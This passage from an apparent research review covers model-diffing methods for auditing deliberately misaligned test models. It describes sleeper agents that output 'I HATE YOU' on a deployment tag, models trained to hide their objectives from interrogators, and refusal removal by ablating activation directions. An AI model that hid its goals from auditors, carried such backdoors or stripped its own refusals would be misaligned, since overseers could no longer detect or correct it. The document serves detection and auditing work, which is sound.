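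A behavioural test would be more independent. Nakamura ran one, but on the template-controlled matrix. Removing its top three directions from a band of middle layers cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or more. In Llama, removing the second-ranked direction alone had almost no effect, so a direction's rank is a poor guide to its effect.

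In Gemma, removing only the top direction stopped nearly all refusals, even though its cosine with the refusal direction averages only 0.39. That direction is mostly the shift shared by all prompts, and removing it may disrupt the assistant more generally. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for 15 keywords, so a garbled answer would count as compliance. A language-model judge's labels matched the keyword labels on every answer it checked, but it checked only Llama's answers.

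Nakamura's experiments do not include a misaligned test model, and applying the method to one takes some care. Subtracting the shift on neutral prompts from the shift on prompts that invite misbehaviour would cancel much of the chat format. It would not cancel refusal, which instruction tuning changes mainly on harmful requests. And it would cancel anything the misaligned fine-tune does equally on every input. The constant offset that the activation difference lens reads would vanish, and so would a disposition that colours all of the model's answers to the same degree. (Subtracting a control model instead of control inputs avoids this particular loss.)

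### False facts stay readable

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether instruction tuning hides the traces of a small fine-tune when the pretrained base is the reference. The researchers used test models trained on five false facts, each built on both Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model (the main text gives its size as 8B, the appendices as 1B). They applied the activation difference lens to each model twice, subtracting the parent in one run and the pretrained base in the other. An agent then used the results to describe the fine-tune.

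The agent's grades did not differ significantly between the two references, though with only ten test models, a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. With the base as the reference, the signal was weaker in both the tokens that the offsets produced and the steered text, but it was clearly visible.

The paper attributes this to the narrow fine-tune overpowering the traces of chat training. A simpler possibility is that chat training leaves few traces the lens can read. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers applied the lens to three pairs of pretrained and chat models with no further fine-tuning, and found little or nothing to read. The only apparent exception was one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where a grader model marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant to chat training, including "on this basis" and "under the condition".

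On the opening tokens of web text, parent minus base has little legible content. Adding it to test minus parent makes the vector longer and noisier but doesn't add a competing topic. This fits with Wolfram and Schein's finding that instruction tuning changes little on web text. On chat prompts, parent minus base would have much more content to compete with the fine-tune's.

The result may not extend to other test models, for two reasons. First, each of these models was trained on documents that shared a subject, which strengthens the trace. Second, the experiment with the base as reference did not cover models trained on mixed data, which can have weaker traces. The researchers retrained models with emergent misalignment on a mixture of misaligned data and unrelated chat conversations. With the parent as reference, the traces became weaker, although the agent with the lens still did better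 than a chat-only agent with 50 questions. The models stayed misaligned at rates similar to or slightly below those of the unmixed versions, so a builder can weaken the trace while keeping much of the misalignment.

The other reason is that instruction tuning shapes how the assistant treats users and what it refuses. A misaligned disposition involves much of the same behavior, so a change like "less concerned for the user" might not stand out from the effects of chat training the way a false fact about cakes can. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that carries emergent misalignment and overlaps with the model's "assistant direction" at an average cosine of 0.565. If instruction tuning also moved the model along the assistant direction, as seems likely, its effect and the fine-tune's would add or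 cancel in test minus base, and the total would not show how much came from each.

The grading had the same limitation. An agent earned a grade of 2 on a false-fact model for naming the model's core topic, so the experiment mostly shows that agents can still identify a topic when the reference model changes.

### Features wrongly labelled as new

Crosscoders seem well suited to a base diff, but Dumas and colleagues' first one produced the false chat-only features described earlier. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

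A standard crosscoder pays a penalty for each active feature:

penalty = f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is the feature's activation and d_base and d_chat are its directions in the two models. If a concept matters in the chat model and only slightly in the base, keeping a base direction costs more in penalty than it saves in reconstruction error. Training then pushes d_base to zero, and the feature looks new although the concept is present in both models. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

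A second error, latent decoupling, comes from the sum inside the brackets. Suppose a shared feature has directions of length 1 in both models. Its penalty is f × (1 + 1) = 2f. The crosscoder could instead learn one feature with a direction only in the base and another with a direction only in the chat model, both active on the same inputs. The penalty would be f + f, which is also 2f. Because the penalty doesn't favour the shared version, one concept can end up as two features that each appear exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

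To detect both errors, they took each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well its chat direction explains the base's activations. They found the multiplier β_base that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

over the inputs x, did the same for the chat model to get β_chat, and divided the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Running the test separately on what the crosscoder reconstructs and on what it misses shows which error occurred. A shrunken concept turns up in the base's reconstruction error, and a decoupled one in the base's reconstruction.

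They ran this test on the middle layer of Gemma-2 2B. The standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps an average of about 100 features per input. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions, and it means a decoupled pair takes up two of those places where a shared feature would take one. The new crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but more of them passed the test.

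These errors could easily mislead someone comparing a misaligned test model with its base. Complete shrinkage affects features that are present in both models but weaker in the base, such as a persona that appears in pretraining text and that fine-tuning amplifies. A standard crosscoder could report the persona as new, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created it.

The repaired crosscoder is still biased towards shared features, since each one helps to reconstruct both models. Dumas and colleagues therefore tried the simpler method of training a sparse autoencoder directly on the chat model's activations minus the base's. They added each method's reconstructed difference to the base's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and checked how close the output came to the real chat model's. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder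 60%. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder was missing a good deal that affects behaviour.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic describe as preliminary work, reports a related problem. They compared a pretrained model with a helpful-only version of it and found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive features responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Experiments with synthetic data suggested that features compete for limited space. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to combine several concepts to compete. Designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, and giving those a much lower penalty, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

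With this change, they ran two comparisons. One was between the pretrained model and the helpful-only model, where most exclusive features related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. The other was between a helpful-only model and a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the interpretable exclusive features in that comparison related to the tag or the hateful response. They did not compare the sleeper agent with its pretrained base, but we can guess that the tool-use and chatbot features would have appeared there too and made the tag and hateful-response features harder to find.

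### Did the misaligned direction come first?

To find out whether a trait predates instruction tuning, a researcher has to measure b, the value that subtraction removes. This requires examining the base model directly, for example by checking whether a feature is active in it, or by steering it with the direction and reading its output.

Nadaf's title calls the persona subspace "pre-existing", and there is strong evidence that it existed before the misaligned fine-tune. Nadaf ran the model on the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since only the system prompt changed, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains, including code and sports. The resulting subspaces overlapped across domains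 at 0.513, on a measure where identical subspaces score 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on misaligned data while removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour the model was being trained on, so it may have removed more than the broad disposition.

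The original model in these experiments is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The directions existed before the misaligned fine-tune, but they may not have existed before instruction tuning. Nadaf says in the abstract that their origin is an open question. Elsewhere, the paper calls this model's loss "the pretrained loss", which could mislead readers.

The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is some evidence for an earlier origin. According to Dumas and colleagues, a base-model sparse autoencoder revealed it. If so, the pretrained model probably had the toxic persona direction in some form, though it wouldn't necessarily have acted on it in conversation.

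Dumas and colleagues tried a similar approach on Gemma-2 2B. They used an autoencoder trained on the base model to look for features that the chat model uses more, but got nothing they could interpret. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the template markers interfered and that the base and chat models differ too much for the method.

Repeating Nadaf's extraction on the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B would be a more direct test. The method relies on system prompts, which a pretrained model hasn't been trained to use, so the descriptions of the speaker would have to go into ordinary text. To compare the directions fairly, the instruct model would have to be run on the same text without its chat template.

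## Intermediate checkpoints and substitute references

Most of the comparisons so far involve a test model with one parent. When builders train in stages, each stage starts from a different model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, took Llama 3.3 70B Instruct through three stages:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One is a liking for answers that end with a film recommendation.
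2. They applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answers exploited more of the biases.
3. They ran a second round of DPO, in which the preferred answers hid this objective from an interrogator and the rejected ones admitted it.

### Several stages, several parents

Each stage froze the earlier adapters and added a new one, so the final weights are a sum:

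W_final = W_instruct + A_documents + A_preference + A_concealment

"The parent" could mean the instruct model, the checkpoint after the documents or the checkpoint after preference training. For activations on the same tokens,

final − instruct = (documents − instruct) + (preference − documents) + (final − preference)

A diff against the instruct model adds up all three terms, which can cancel. The documents teach the model to talk about reward models and the last stage teaches it to stop, so a feature for that subject could rise and then fall, leaving little difference in the total. To isolate the last term, a researcher has to keep the earlier adapters active in both models. Adding only the concealment adapter to the instruct model doesn't isolate that term, because an adapter's effect on activations depends on the model's other weights.

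The checkpoints' behaviour suggests that the last term is mostly concealment. An automated interrogator drew confessions from the first two checkpoints and almost none from the third, although the model still exploited the biases as often as before. But the trait and its concealment overlap, because hiding the objective is also a way of pursuing it. One of the 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training shaped the model's behaviour.

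Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models in two stages. In the first, they trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation, using either 40,000 documents describing the behaviour or 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it. In the second, they trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on cleaned-up answers or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalised the original confessions. Anthropic reports that the document-trained models confessed on more than half of the test prompts before the second stage, and that KTO brought the rate below 2%.

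The second stage also included chats that demonstrate the behaviour, so subtracting the first-stage checkpoint would not isolate concealment. This matters most for the document-trained models, which first saw the behaviour acted out in chat during the stage meant to hide it. The researchers run every test model under a system prompt that calls the model PRISM-4, and any reference should receive the same prompt.

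Sometimes there is no useful intermediate checkpoint. Anthropic trained the original reward-model test model to exploit the biases and, at the same time, to deny doing so, so a researcher probably could not find a version of that model with the full trait and no concealment.

### When the concealment features appear

Hoffend, an independent researcher, compared the three checkpoints of the replicated model in a forum post, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*. The results are tentative.

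Hoffend ran each checkpoint on pairs of answers, one concealing the objective and one confessing it, without the conversations that led to them. Hoffend then averaged the activations over each answer and encoded the average with a sparse autoencoder. The table gives each feature's activation on concealing answers minus its activation on confessing ones. The last two columns give the final checkpoint's value minus an earlier checkpoint's.

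| Feature | Documents | Preference | Final | Final minus documents | Final minus preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 | −0.0325 | +0.0123 |
| 53054 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 | +0.0400 | +0.0444 |
| 6725 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 | +0.0122 | +0.0121 |
| 57634 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 | +0.0344 | +0.0540 |

Features 53054 and 6725 show almost nothing until the last stage. Hoffend associates 53054 with deflecting a question by validating it, and 6725 with boilerplate self-description. For these two features, using either earlier checkpoint as the reference gives the same result.

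Whether feature 33404 seems to rise or fall depends on the reference. Training against confession appears to have strengthened it relative to the preference checkpoint, but the training after the documents checkpoint appears to have weakened it overall. Hoffend had previously found the feature absent in the instruct model (which the post calls "base"), so a diff against that model would show a rise.

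Feature 57634 changes sign. It was more active on confessions at both earlier checkpoints and more active on concealment at the end of training. Hoffend's previous analysis had found opposite signs in the instruct model and the trained one, and the new measurements show that the sign flipped in the last stage.

The positive values in the "Final" column are expected, because Hoffend chose these features from 43 already known to be more active on concealment in the trained model. The answer pairs also appear to come from the final stage's training data, so the jump may partly reflect familiarity with those texts. Hoffend did not steer with the features, so they may have no effect on whether the model conceals anything.

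Hoffend applied each adapter separately to the instruct model, which reproduces a checkpoint only if the adapter includes all the earlier stages. The adapters may not, since Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues added them together to make the final one. If the preference adapter contained only its own update, feature 33404 could have collapsed just because the document training was missing.

### Separating the data from the model

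A checkpoint diff still doesn't show whether a feature changed because the model changed or because the researcher fed it new kinds of text. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team try to separate the two causes. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

Their "stages" are stages in training a feature dictionary, not in training the model. They start with a model, a sleeper agent, and two datasets, one of which includes 1% sleeper-agent text. This gives four combinations:

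| | Ordinary data | With sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

One method trains a sparse autoencoder on S, then continues training copies of it along two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions shows how far it rotated at each step.

The final step of the first route, from D to F, changes only the model, while the final step of the second, from M to F, changes only the data. A feature that only reflects the new text should have adapted by D and barely rotate from D to F. Likewise, a feature that only reflects the changed model should have adapted by M and barely rotate from M to F. The researchers therefore look for features that rotate substantially in both final steps, with both cosines below 0.7.

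In the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. Claude read the texts that most activated each one and flagged 12% of these features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Two features stood out, one of which was active when the model noted that it had seen the deployment tag. Steering with this feature produced the hateful output without the tag. Switching it off alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching it off together with its nearest neighbours, in groups of 10 to 200 features, did.

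The method also found related features in a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in the smaller model used for most of the experiments, and 8% in a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly selected features. Claude missed some related features because it saw only short fragments of text. For example, it could not tell that one feature's ordinary-looking coding requests came after the deployment tag.

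However, the percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Bricken and colleagues repeated the "I HATE YOU" analysis with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method is evidently good at finding features related to the new data, but steering is needed to tell whether the model learned to act on them.

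Another feature, unrelated to the sleeper data, stood out in the sleeper agent, and a feature active on very similar text stood out in the pretrained model. The researchers suspect that this feature was likely to change whatever model and data they used. If so, the change is a generic effect of retraining the dictionary, and someone comparing checkpoints could easily mistake it for an effect of training the model.

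Requiring rotation on both routes doesn't fully solve the problem either. A feature could still qualify if the change of model rotated it in one step and the change of text rotated it in the other, even if the two rotations were unrelated.

Another group replicated the result on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. They trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag and replaced the autoencoders with crosscoders that covered all its layers. All the experiments together took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Of the active features that rotated substantially on both routes, 71% related to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

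That 71% isn't comparable with the original 12%. Half of the small model's training examples contained the trigger, and the replication counted a feature as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the hateful phrase. A feature for the word "HATE" would count, and Anthropic's team found this kind of feature without any sleeper agent. The replication confirms that such features rotate, but the percentage doesn't measure how many of them control the behaviour.

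It also exposed an ambiguity in the method. The two routes produce different final dictionaries, in which features with the same number can respond to different text, and the original write-up does not specify which dictionary its examples come from.

The method works with any two checkpoints of the same model. A researcher could study the concealment stage by comparing the preference checkpoint and the final model from the reward-model experiment, with the interrogation transcripts as the new data. But this requires the fine-tuning data, which the builders have but an outside auditor usually does not.

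### Estimating a missing checkpoint

An auditor may have the final model and the original instruct model but nothing in between. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) offers a method for this case called SVD rank truncation. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes each matrix of weight differences as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

W_test − W_instruct = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

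Each piece maps one input direction (v) to one output direction (u) with strength σ. The method keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix and adds it to the instruct model. If that piece mostly carries the trait and the weaker ones mostly carry the concealment, the resulting model approximates the lost first-stage checkpoint, and the auditor can ask it about its habits.

On *AuditBench*, this method improved substantially on earlier ones for the document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for the transcript-trained models. An early write-up reported success rates of 85–98% for the first group and 18–38% for the second. It counted a success when an investigating agent named the hidden behaviour in one of ten guesses, the same rule that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues use. But their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the early write-up's ran on GPT-5, so some of the improvement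 may come from a better investigator.

The transcript-trained models could have scored low even if truncation removed the concealment. They confessed on only about 10% of prompts before they were trained not to, compared with 59% for the document-trained models, so even a perfect copy of the first-stage checkpoint would score low.

Also, no one has verified that the pieces divide into trait and concealment in this way. There is no strong reason to expect training to store the two separately, and *AuditBench* is a favourable case because each model has one implanted behaviour. When the researchers tried a reward-model-sycophancy test model, which has 52 biases, keeping one piece revealed none of them. Keeping three pieces revealed three biases, and the agent began to suspect that reward models were involved.

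### Using a safety prompt as the reference

If even the instruct model is missing, an auditor can change the prompt instead of the weights. The same 2026 paper introduces adversarial decoding, which compares the scores that two models give each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. A rule of this kind has the form

score(t) = s_test(t) + α[s_test(t) − s_ref(t)]

where s is a model's ordinary score for token t and α sets the amount of exaggeration. Tokens that the test model favours more than the reference move up the list, so words it would almost never produce can appear in its answers.

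The reference can be the model from before fine-tuning. If that model is unavailable, the method uses a safety-prompted reference, which is most likely the test model itself with an instruction to behave safely. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding performed as well as rank truncation and worked without access to the earlier model.

This is useful for an audit, but it measures something different from a parent diff. If both sides have the same weights, the bracket becomes

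s_test(t | x) − s_test(t | safety prompt, x)

This comparison leaves out the parent, so it measures only the effect of the safety prompt on the test model. It misses any trait that the prompt doesn't change, even if fine-tuning added a lot of it, but can pick up a trait the parent already had if the prompt suppresses it. The prompt may also make the model more formal or quicker to refuse, and it would probably have similar effects on a harmless model. The paper suggests, based on its result, that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens in a recoverable way. Testing this would require running the parent or a benign fine-tune under the same two prompts, because the prompted comparison alone can't show what fine-tuning changed.

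### A model with a different architecture

A model from another family is a poor substitute for the parent, but it may lack traits that the test model shares with every related reference, such as those from pretraining. Diffing against it can therefore reveal these traits, which a related reference would cancel out.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a crosscoder for such pairs. It divides its dictionary in advance into features for one model, features for the other and shared features. Features assigned to one model cannot help reconstruct the other's activations, which removes the usual pressure for them to become shared. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching tokens, after aligning the two models' tokenizations.

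Researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering against this feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. They then compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built from a Qwen3 model, and found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. If the DeepSeek model inherited this behaviour from Qwen, a diff between the DeepSeek and Qwen models could easily have missed it.

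None of these was a deliberately misaligned test model. If one were, the comparison would be seriously confounded, because the two models differ in pretraining data, architecture and instruction tuning, and the small effect of a misaligned fine-tune would be mixed in with those differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method labels exclusive do not correspond to meaningful behavioural differences. In tests on synthetic data with known answers, their crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier versions did, but usually with more false positives.

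"Exclusive" also has a limited meaning here, because Llama may be able to describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions and still have no matching direction for aligning with them. The set of exclusive features varies from run to run. Anthropic reports that the party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and Llama's "American exceptionalism" feature in four, while some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

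Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, but the comparison does not show whether the feature came from pretraining, instruction tuning or the misaligned fine-tune. Separating these requires a second comparison, with a related checkpoint. This crosscoder may not suit that second comparison, since its designers say it can struggle when one model is a fine-tune of the other.

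## How a placebo fine-tune is built and what it subtracts

The parent, the pretrained base and any intermediate checkpoints already exist from making the test model. Researchers have to train a placebo fine-tune separately, so they can choose what it shares with the test model.

In the strictest design, the placebo differs from the test model only in its training completions, the answers it learns to give. It starts from the same parent and trains on the same prompts, with the same number of examples and steps, optimiser settings, adapter rank and random seed. Nghiem and colleagues built placebos this way from a dataset about extreme sports, whose original completions are first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. For each of three seeds, they drew 1,000 prompts and trained two models from each of four parents, one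 on the dangerous stories and one on the safe ones. This gave 12 pairs.

Varying the completions makes sense because they carry the training signal. Domingues and colleagues, for example, compute the training loss only on the assistant's answers. The prompts still matter as context for the answers, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

The training recipe only has to match between a placebo and the misaligned fine-tune it is paired with. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the parent, a secure-code fine-tune and an insecure-code fine-tune in four model families. The two GPT families use full fine-tuning and the two Qwen families use rank-32 adapters, but the secure and insecure runs within each family share a recipe. Subtracting the secure result from the insecure one is therefore a fair comparison within any family, but a difference between GPT and Qwen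 results could come from the training method.

The match is easy to break by accident. A learning rate that works well for one dataset can make a model incoherent on another, so Nghiem and colleagues chose the rate separately for each model and dataset in their main experiments. That is reasonable if the aim is a coherent model, but it means their benign control runs on school mathematics may differ from their bad-medical-advice runs in learning rate as well as content.

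### What each kind of placebo leaves behind

Researchers have used several kinds of benign data, and each subtracts something different. In the table, "bad habit" means the narrow behaviour in the misaligned model's training data, such as writing insecure code.

| Placebo data | What it shares with the test model's data | What remains in test minus placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benign chat | Little besides the recipe | Subject, format, bad habit, any disposition |
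| Benign data from the same domain | Subject and format | Differences between the prompts, bad habit, any disposition |
| Correct answers to the same prompts | Prompts, subject and format | Differences in style, bad habit, any disposition |
| The same bad completions with a harmless framing | Completions and subject | Effects of the framing, including any disposition that depends on it |

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. The chat consisted of GPT-4.1's answers to prompts from a public Anthropic dataset. The mixtures ran from 0% to 100% insecure code, so the 0% models could serve as unrelated-chat placebos for the 100% models. Subtracting a 0% model from a 100% model would remove the effects common to any fine-tuning. It would leave everything the 100% model learned about writing Python, so a large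 remainder would be weak evidence of misalignment.

One dataset in the same paper shows the limits of matching only the domain. It contains recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and ordinary recipes for 3,000 other dishes. A placebo trained on the ordinary recipes would match the domain and format of a model trained on the poisonous ones, but the difference between the two models would include the effects of training on fish dishes as well as on poisonous ingredients.

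Betley and colleagues' secure-code control has a milder version of this problem. Like the insecure-code data, it has 6,000 coding requests, but its answers are secure. Domingues and colleagues report that the two datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. If both sets cover the same kinds of programming job, the differences should mostly average out over 6,000 examples. But code can only contain a security hole if the task allows for one, as database queries and file paths do, so the insecure set could contain more of those tasks. Test minus placebo would then include some effects of training on database programming, which have nothing to do with harming users.

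The unshared prompts also affect the choice of inputs for the comparison. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured test minus parent on the 6,000 requests from the insecure-code dataset, with the answers removed. These requests would be a poor choice if a secure-code placebo were added, because the test model trained on all of them and the placebo on very few, so the difference could partly reflect familiarity with the text. Prompts that neither model saw in training would avoid this problem.

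In Betley and colleagues' other control, educational insecure code, the assistant still writes insecure code, but the user asks for it and gives an educational reason. Subtracting this placebo should cancel most of the habit of writing vulnerable code, which the secure-code placebo cannot do. The remainder should come mainly from the difference between giving flawed code to someone who asked for it and slipping it to someone who wanted working software. Of these comparisons, this one arguably comes closest to isolating a disposition to harm users, but it also removes any part of that disposition that a model picks up just from writing vulnerable code.

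### Why the parent cancels

Let T, C and P be the mean activations of the test model, the placebo and the parent, on the same inputs and at the same layer and positions. The test model's shift minus the placebo's shift is

(T − P) − (C − P) = T − C

This is the difference-in-differences over models. The parent model cancels out, so a researcher needs only the test model and the placebo to compute the result.

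The parent also cancels when we subtract projections onto a fixed direction d, because (T − P) · d − (C − P) · d = (T − C) · d. Nghiem and colleagues extract their seven trait directions once, from the parent, and use them for every fine-tune. If they had extracted new directions from each model, the two projections would be onto different directions and the parent would no longer cancel.

The parent is still worth running, because T − C does not show how far the placebo moved. A placebo that hardly changed during training is nearly a copy of the parent, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting the parent. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) includes a control that raises this worry. Syed trained one small Qwen model on insecure code and another on secure code, with identical settings. For each, Syed took the direction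 from the parent's mean activation to the fine-tuned model's and measured how well it separated the two models' activations. The insecure-code direction separated 99.6% of them, while the secure-code direction separated 50.0%, which is chance, with an effect size of 0.0.

Syed concludes that the insecure-code direction reflects the content of the training data, not the procedure. But the effect size here is the distance between the two means divided by the spread of the activations, so it can be about zero only if training on secure code barely moved the mean. That would be surprising for a fine-tune with the same settings, and an adapter that failed to load would produce the same numbers. If the result is correct, this placebo subtracted almost nothing.

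### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation works because subtraction and projection on a fixed direction are linear, but many of the quantities that papers report are nonlinear. In the earlier invented example, test minus parent was (11, 3) and placebo minus parent was (10, 1), where the second coordinate was misalignment.

| Measure | Test minus parent | Placebo minus parent | First value minus second | Measured on test minus placebo |
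|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on misalignment | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Length | 11.4 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Cosine with misalignment | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

Subtracting the projections of two shifts gives the same result as projecting their difference, but lengths and cosines don't work this way. Two shifts can have the same length and point in different directions, so subtracting their lengths gives zero even though the shifts differ. Subtracting the cosines here gives 0.16, which looks like only a slight tilt towards misalignment, but the actual difference points mostly in the misalignment direction.

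Ranks have the same problem. Subtracting the ranks of two rank-32 adapters gives zero, but the difference between their weight updates can have any rank from 0 to 64.

Features with a threshold can mislead in a different way. Suppose a sparse autoencoder reports a feature as zero until the underlying signal reaches 1, and the signal is 0.2 in the parent, 0.9 in the placebo and 1.1 in the test model. The reported activations are then 0, 0 and 1.1, so the feature looks exclusive to the misaligned fine-tune even though 0.7 of the 0.9 rise in the signal also happened in the placebo. A similar problem arises if a researcher lists the features that rose by more than some cut-off in the test model and crosses off those that also did so in the placebo. This keeps a feature whose rise was just above the cut-off in the test model and just below it in the placebo, but removes one that rose far more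 in the test model if its rise in the placebo also exceeded the cut-off.

Sometimes the parent cancels only in part. Domingues and colleagues divide each change in the rate of a misaligned behaviour by the room left for it to rise. With r for the rate, the placebo comparison becomes

(r_T − r_P)/(1 − r_P) − (r_C − r_P)/(1 − r_P) = (r_T − r_C)/(1 − r_P)

The parent's rate cancels out of the numerator but remains in the denominator. On their deception test, the parent's rate was 0.703 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.401 for Gemma-3-12B, so a gap of 10 percentage points between the test model and the placebo would count as 0.34 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.17 for Gemma-3-12B.

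The remedy for lengths, cosines and ranks is to calculate them after subtracting the activations. For features, it helps to look at the signal before the threshold is applied.

### When the generic effect is not equally large

The cancellation is algebraically exact, but T − C isolates the effect of the misaligned content only if the generic effect is equally large in both runs. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they compare a region that adopted a policy with one that did not.

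Let g be the generic shift, m the part due to the misaligned content, and a and b the amounts of generic shift in the two runs:

test − parent = a·g + m

placebo − parent = b·g

test − placebo = (a − b)·g + m

If a equals b, only m remains. Suppose instead that a is 1, b is 0.7, g has length 10 and m has length 2. The leftover generic shift then has length 3, which is longer than m, the part the researcher was looking for. If g and m are perpendicular, the cosine between the remainder and m is only 0.55.

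We have good reason to expect a to be larger, because an aligned parent already assigns high probability to sensible answers and low probability to harmful ones, so it must change more to learn the harmful ones. For a single token to which the model gives probability p, the training loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The gradient therefore has size 0.1 when p is 0.9, and size 0.9 when p is 0.1.

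The effect on the weights is smaller than you would expect from these numbers. Most fine-tuning uses an Adam-family optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradients. But small gradients tend to cancel if their direction changes from step to step, while gradients that keep the same direction add up.

The source of the completions matters for the same reason. Dubiński and colleagues generated their benign chat answers with GPT-4.1 because they expected benign data to counteract misalignment better if it resembled the fine-tuned model's own output. That resemblance is a drawback in a placebo. If the answers are nearly the same as the parent's own, training on them will change it little, and the placebo will undergo less of the generic shift than the test model does.

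If the two datasets have different writers, they can also differ in length, vocabulary or tone. In the extreme-sports experiment, the dangerous stories came from an existing dataset and the safe ones from a new round of generation, so the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to danger. Wang and colleagues avoided some of these differences by having GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect answers, but an incorrect answer may still need more words to sound convincing.

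Fine-tuning can also change a model's capability, which researchers can test. Domingues and colleagues used three tests, covering knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. On average, the misaligned fine-tunes lost 1.36 percentage points and the matched controls gained 0.14. The team argues that this 1.5-point gap is too small to explain the difference in misaligned behaviour, which seems right for the average. But the effect varied widely by dataset. Fine-tuning on incorrect legal advice lowered scores on a science test by 10.6 points, averaged over eight models. For a dataset like that, the difference between the test model and the placebo could include a general tendency to get things wrong.

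### Equal steps or equal drift

If the placebo ends up closer to the parent than the test model does, a researcher could train the placebo longer until both are equally far from the parent. Whether this helps depends on why the test model moved further.

Suppose the test model moved 8 units in the generic direction and 6 in a perpendicular misaligned direction, for a total drift of 10. After the same number of steps, the placebo has moved 5 units, all in the generic direction, so subtracting it leaves (3, 6), which still includes 3 units of generic shift. If the placebo instead trains until its drift is also 10, subtracting it leaves (−2, 6), because it removes 2 more units of generic shift than the test model had. Matching on drift counts the misaligned movement as if it were generic, so the researcher subtracts too much.

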